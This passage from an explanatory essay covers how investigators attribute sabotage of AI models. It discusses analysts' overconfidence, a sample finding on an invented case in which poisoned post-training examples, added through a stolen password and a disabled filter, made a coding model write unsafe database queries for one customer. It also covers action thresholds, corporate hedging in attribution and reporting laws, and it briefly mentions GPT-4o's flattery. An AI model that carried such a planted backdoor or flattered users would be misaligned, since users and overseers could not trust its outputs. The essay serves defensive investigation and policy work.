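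The people who write such judgements also tend to be overconfident. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) analysed 63,130 estimates by 1,894 officials from NATO allies and partners, mostly of whether statements about world affairs were true. When the officials gave a statement a 90% chance, it was true only 58% of the time. Their numerical answers also showed a bias towards believing false statements. Statements rated at 90% were true 33 percentage points less often than estimated, while those rated at 10% were true 22 points more often. Two minutes of training significantly reduced the overconfidence.

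These were quick survey answers, not finished intelligence, and the article cites an earlier study of 1,514 Canadian intelligence forecasts that found analysts too cautious. Nobody has comparable figures for people who investigate AI models. Until someone does, investigators could guard against the bias by estimating the chances of sabotage and of an accident on separate days, then checking that the two don't add up to more than 100%.

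### A sample finding

A finding in the invented case of the payments firm might read as follows. It uses the American phrases, and each likelihood assumes that the previous judgement is correct. The details about retesting and the age of the logs are new.

> The coding model writes unsafe database queries far more often for the payments firm than for other customers. This finding covers the version released in March and the evidence available on 14 May. The 300 examples in the post-training data almost certainly (95–99%) taught the model this behaviour. Confidence is high because the fault disappeared when engineers retrained the model without them, and the payments firm confirmed the result with its own prompts. Whoever added the examples very likely (80–95%) meant to make the model unsafe. Confidence in this is moderate because, although someone used a stolen password and switched off a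 filter, all the logs come from the developer. An employee who had added the examples carelessly could have faked a break-in to hide the mistake. The culprit was likely (55–80%) a current or former employee. Confidence in this is low because the logs show nobody exploring the system beforehand but cover only the previous three weeks. No evidence identifies an individual or implicates another company or a government. Investigators have not found the computer used for the login and do not know how the intruder got the password. New evidence could change these judgements. An older public copy of the examples would make an accident more likely. Signs of exploration from a second stolen account would point to an outsider. A draft of the examples on an employee's laptop would strengthen the findings on intent and identity.

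Every judgement here is "likely" or better, but a headline such as "Employee sabotaged AI model" is true only if all three are. Multiplying the lower ends of the ranges gives 0.95 × 0.80 × 0.55, or about 42%, and multiplying the upper ends gives about 75%, so the headline could be more likely false than true. A company that publishes only the most dramatic sentence of such a finding, or lets a journalist combine the judgements into one, loses most of the benefit of stating them separately.

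### Which actions need which findings?

A developer doesn't need to know who tampered with a model before withdrawing it. Suppose withdrawing the model for a week would cost $100,000 and prevent any attack that week, and an attack would cost customers $5 million. Withdrawal is worthwhile if the chance of an attack that week is above 2%, because 2% of $5 million is $100,000.

An accuser has to consider the harm to a party that may be innocent. If wrongly accusing a company is nine times as bad as failing to accuse a guilty one, the accuser should be at least 90% sure. The survey of NATO officials suggests that many people who feel 90% sure are overconfident.

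The thresholds below are suggestions, and no agency or company is known to have adopted them.

| Action | What investigators must establish | Likelihood | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warn users | The fault could harm them | A few per cent, if the harm is serious | Low |
| Withdraw the model | The fault could harm users more than withdrawal would | A few per cent, or more if customers depend on the model | Low |
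| Retrain the model | Cause | Over 55% | Moderate |
| Publicly accuse a company | Cause, intent and identity together | Over 90% | High, with evidence from outside the accuser's systems |
| Sanction a state | The same, and the state's degree of responsibility | Over 95% | High, with evidence that allies have examined |

A developer needs stronger evidence to retrain a model than to withdraw it, because if it removes the wrong data, it pays for a new training run and the fault remains. The developer can send warnings first. It could tell the payments firm to check its database queries but not mention sabotage, which would protect the firm without alerting the culprit to the investigation.

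When a state is suspected, the degree of its involvement matters as well as the probability. Smith and colleagues suggest that a diplomatic protest may suit an operation that a government only shaped, while one carried out by an integrated part of the state could justify sanctions or legal action. They also distinguish between attributing an operation to people based in a country and attributing it to an organisation acting on that country's behalf. Even perfect proof that a poisoned file came from an office in Moscow would establish only that the people responsible were based in Russia.

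### Who can be believed?

The developer usually controls the best evidence and may also be responsible for the fault. Its account is more believable when it admits something embarrassing, such as careless data collection, than when it blames a foreign intruder. Even an admission isn't conclusive, because the developer might confess to a small mistake to end questions about a larger one.

Outside accusers have interests too, as Anthropic did in the distillation case and Hirundo did in its test of Qwen3-Coder. But whether others can check a claim is usually a better guide to its value than whether the accuser gains from it. Anyone can download Qwen3-Coder and repeat Hirundo's test, while outsiders can't inspect Anthropic's traffic records.

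Commercial interests can also make a company say less than it believes. Unit 42, which is owned by Palo Alto Networks, reported that a group it called TGR-STA-1030 had broken into government and critical infrastructure organisations in 37 countries. Two anonymous sources told Reuters that a draft tied the group to Beijing, but that executives had the wording changed to a "state-aligned group that operates out of Asia" (Insurance Journal, 2026). China had recently banned software from about 15 American and Israeli security companies, including Palo Alto, and the sources said the executives feared retaliation against staff in China or clients elsewhere.

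Palo Alto first told Reuters, "Attribution is irrelevant." A spokeswoman then called any link to China's procurement rules "speculative and false" and said the company had chosen its words to inform and protect governments.

The account remains unproven because the sources didn't give the draft's exact wording or name the executives. It is plausible, though, because the published report contained several clues pointing to China. The hackers' activity matched a time zone that includes China, and they turned to Czech government systems after the Czech president met the Dalai Lama. A researcher at the rival company SentinelOne also linked similar activity to China. Palo Alto had five offices in China and, according to LinkedIn, more than 70 staff there. In August 2026, China's internet regulator began reviewing Palo Alto's products (Xinhua, *China's cybersecurity regulator conducts review of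 Palo Alto Networks products*, 2026), but the announcement didn't connect the review to any attribution.

If the sources are right, readers of Unit 42's report couldn't tell whether its caution reflected limits in the evidence or business concerns. Unit 42's careful grading of sources and its review board can't solve this problem, because the change came after the analysts had finished. An honest announcement would say whether the investigators don't know who did it or have a view they won't publish. An AI company with customers or staff in a suspect's country would face the same temptation to withhold its view.

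*If we can't name China's cyberattacks, we lose trust in ourselves*, an opinion piece in The Strategist, calls for a "patriotic partnership" between Western governments and industry. This might make companies more willing to name China, but it would also give them a reason to do so on weak evidence.

Governments can reduce the risk of retaliation by making an accusation together. In October 2026, ten agencies from seven countries, including the FBI, CISA, NSA and NCSC-UK, issued *Chinese Government-linked Cyber Threat Actors Combine Automated and Hands-on Hacking Tools*. It names a company, Integrity Technology Group, that allegedly enabled the attacks, and comes with a downloadable list of indicators that defenders can compare with their own records. Allied agencies often share intelligence, so the ten signatures don't necessarily reflect ten independent investigations.

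### Would an independent body help?

*Stateless Attribution* (Davis, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2017), a report from the American research organisation RAND, proposed a global consortium to attribute major cyber attacks. Its members would be technical, legal and policy experts from companies, universities and research organisations, and governments would have no formal representation. The consortium would investigate with the victim's cooperation and publish its findings for others to examine.

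Investigating an AI model would require the developer's cooperation, not just the victim's. The payments firm could invite the consortium in, but only the developer could provide the training data and logs. A customer with enough bargaining power could require this access in its contract. The METR and Redwood Research inquiry at OpenAI shows that outsiders can do such work if the developer cooperates.

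The legal scholar Kristen Eichensehr focuses more on the evidence than on who presents it. In *The Law and Politics of Cyberattack Attribution* (2020), Eichensehr argues that international law should require a government that publicly blames another state for a cyberattack to disclose enough evidence for others to cross-check the claim. Eichensehr also argues that an international body should add to the existing variety of investigators rather than replace them.

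Governments object that disclosure can expose their sources. In model investigations, publishing a trigger may also let others exploit every copy of the model still in use. An accuser could instead give the trigger and the weights to two outside laboratories and publish their results. It could also publish hashes of the poisoned files, so that other developers could search for exact copies without receiving the files. This is less than full disclosure, but it is much better than asking the public to trust the accuser.

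Banerjee and Aarne propose an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center under the US Department of Homeland Security. Its members would be five American AI developers, four cloud companies and agencies including the NSA and FBI. Companies would report incidents and new attack methods, and the agencies would supply attacker profiles and analysis linking methods to particular adversaries. A trade body, the Frontier Model Forum, already has an information-sharing agreement, but it lacks government participation and legal protection. Banerjee and Aarne say existing exemptions from competition law may not cover information about data poisoning, so the department would need to create a new one.

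Such a centre would be well placed to notice that the same person had tampered with two companies' models. It would be less suited to announcing the finding. Its members would include potential suspects and their competitors, and all of them would be American, so a finding against a Chinese company would persuade few people in China. If the centre suspected an insider at a member company, it would also have to keep that company's representatives away from the evidence. It would be better at supplying leads to an independent investigation.

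### Must a developer report tampering?

Two American state laws set deadlines for reporting serious AI incidents, but most tampering would probably fall outside them. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days after discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to the state. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. The definition covers unauthorised access to or modification of a model's weights, but only if it results in death or bodily injury. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law limits to events on the scale of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report.

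The payments firm's case would not qualify in California, because nobody was hurt and the damage was far below $1 billion. If somebody had died, it would be less clear whether the case qualified. A saboteur who edits the weights directly has plainly modified them without permission, but if the saboteur poisons the data instead, the developer's own authorised training run changes the weights, and a court might have to decide whether that counts as unauthorised modification. Contracts and other laws may still require the developer to inform its customers.

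When a deadline does apply, it will almost always pass before investigators can identify anyone. Unit 42's six-month observation period is far longer than either deadline, and even a retraining experiment may take more than 72 hours. A first report should therefore describe the behaviour, the affected versions and the steps taken to protect users, and list the cause, intent and identity of those responsible as unknown unless there is good evidence for them. It should also give a date for the next update.

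The developer will probably have to correct its first explanation, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o's flattery. ODNI requires analysts to state when a judgement differs from an earlier published one and to explain what new information or reasoning changed it. A developer that follows this rule can revise its account without appearing to hide the earlier version. Correcting an accusation is much harder, because the company or person named in the first report may already have lost customers or a job.
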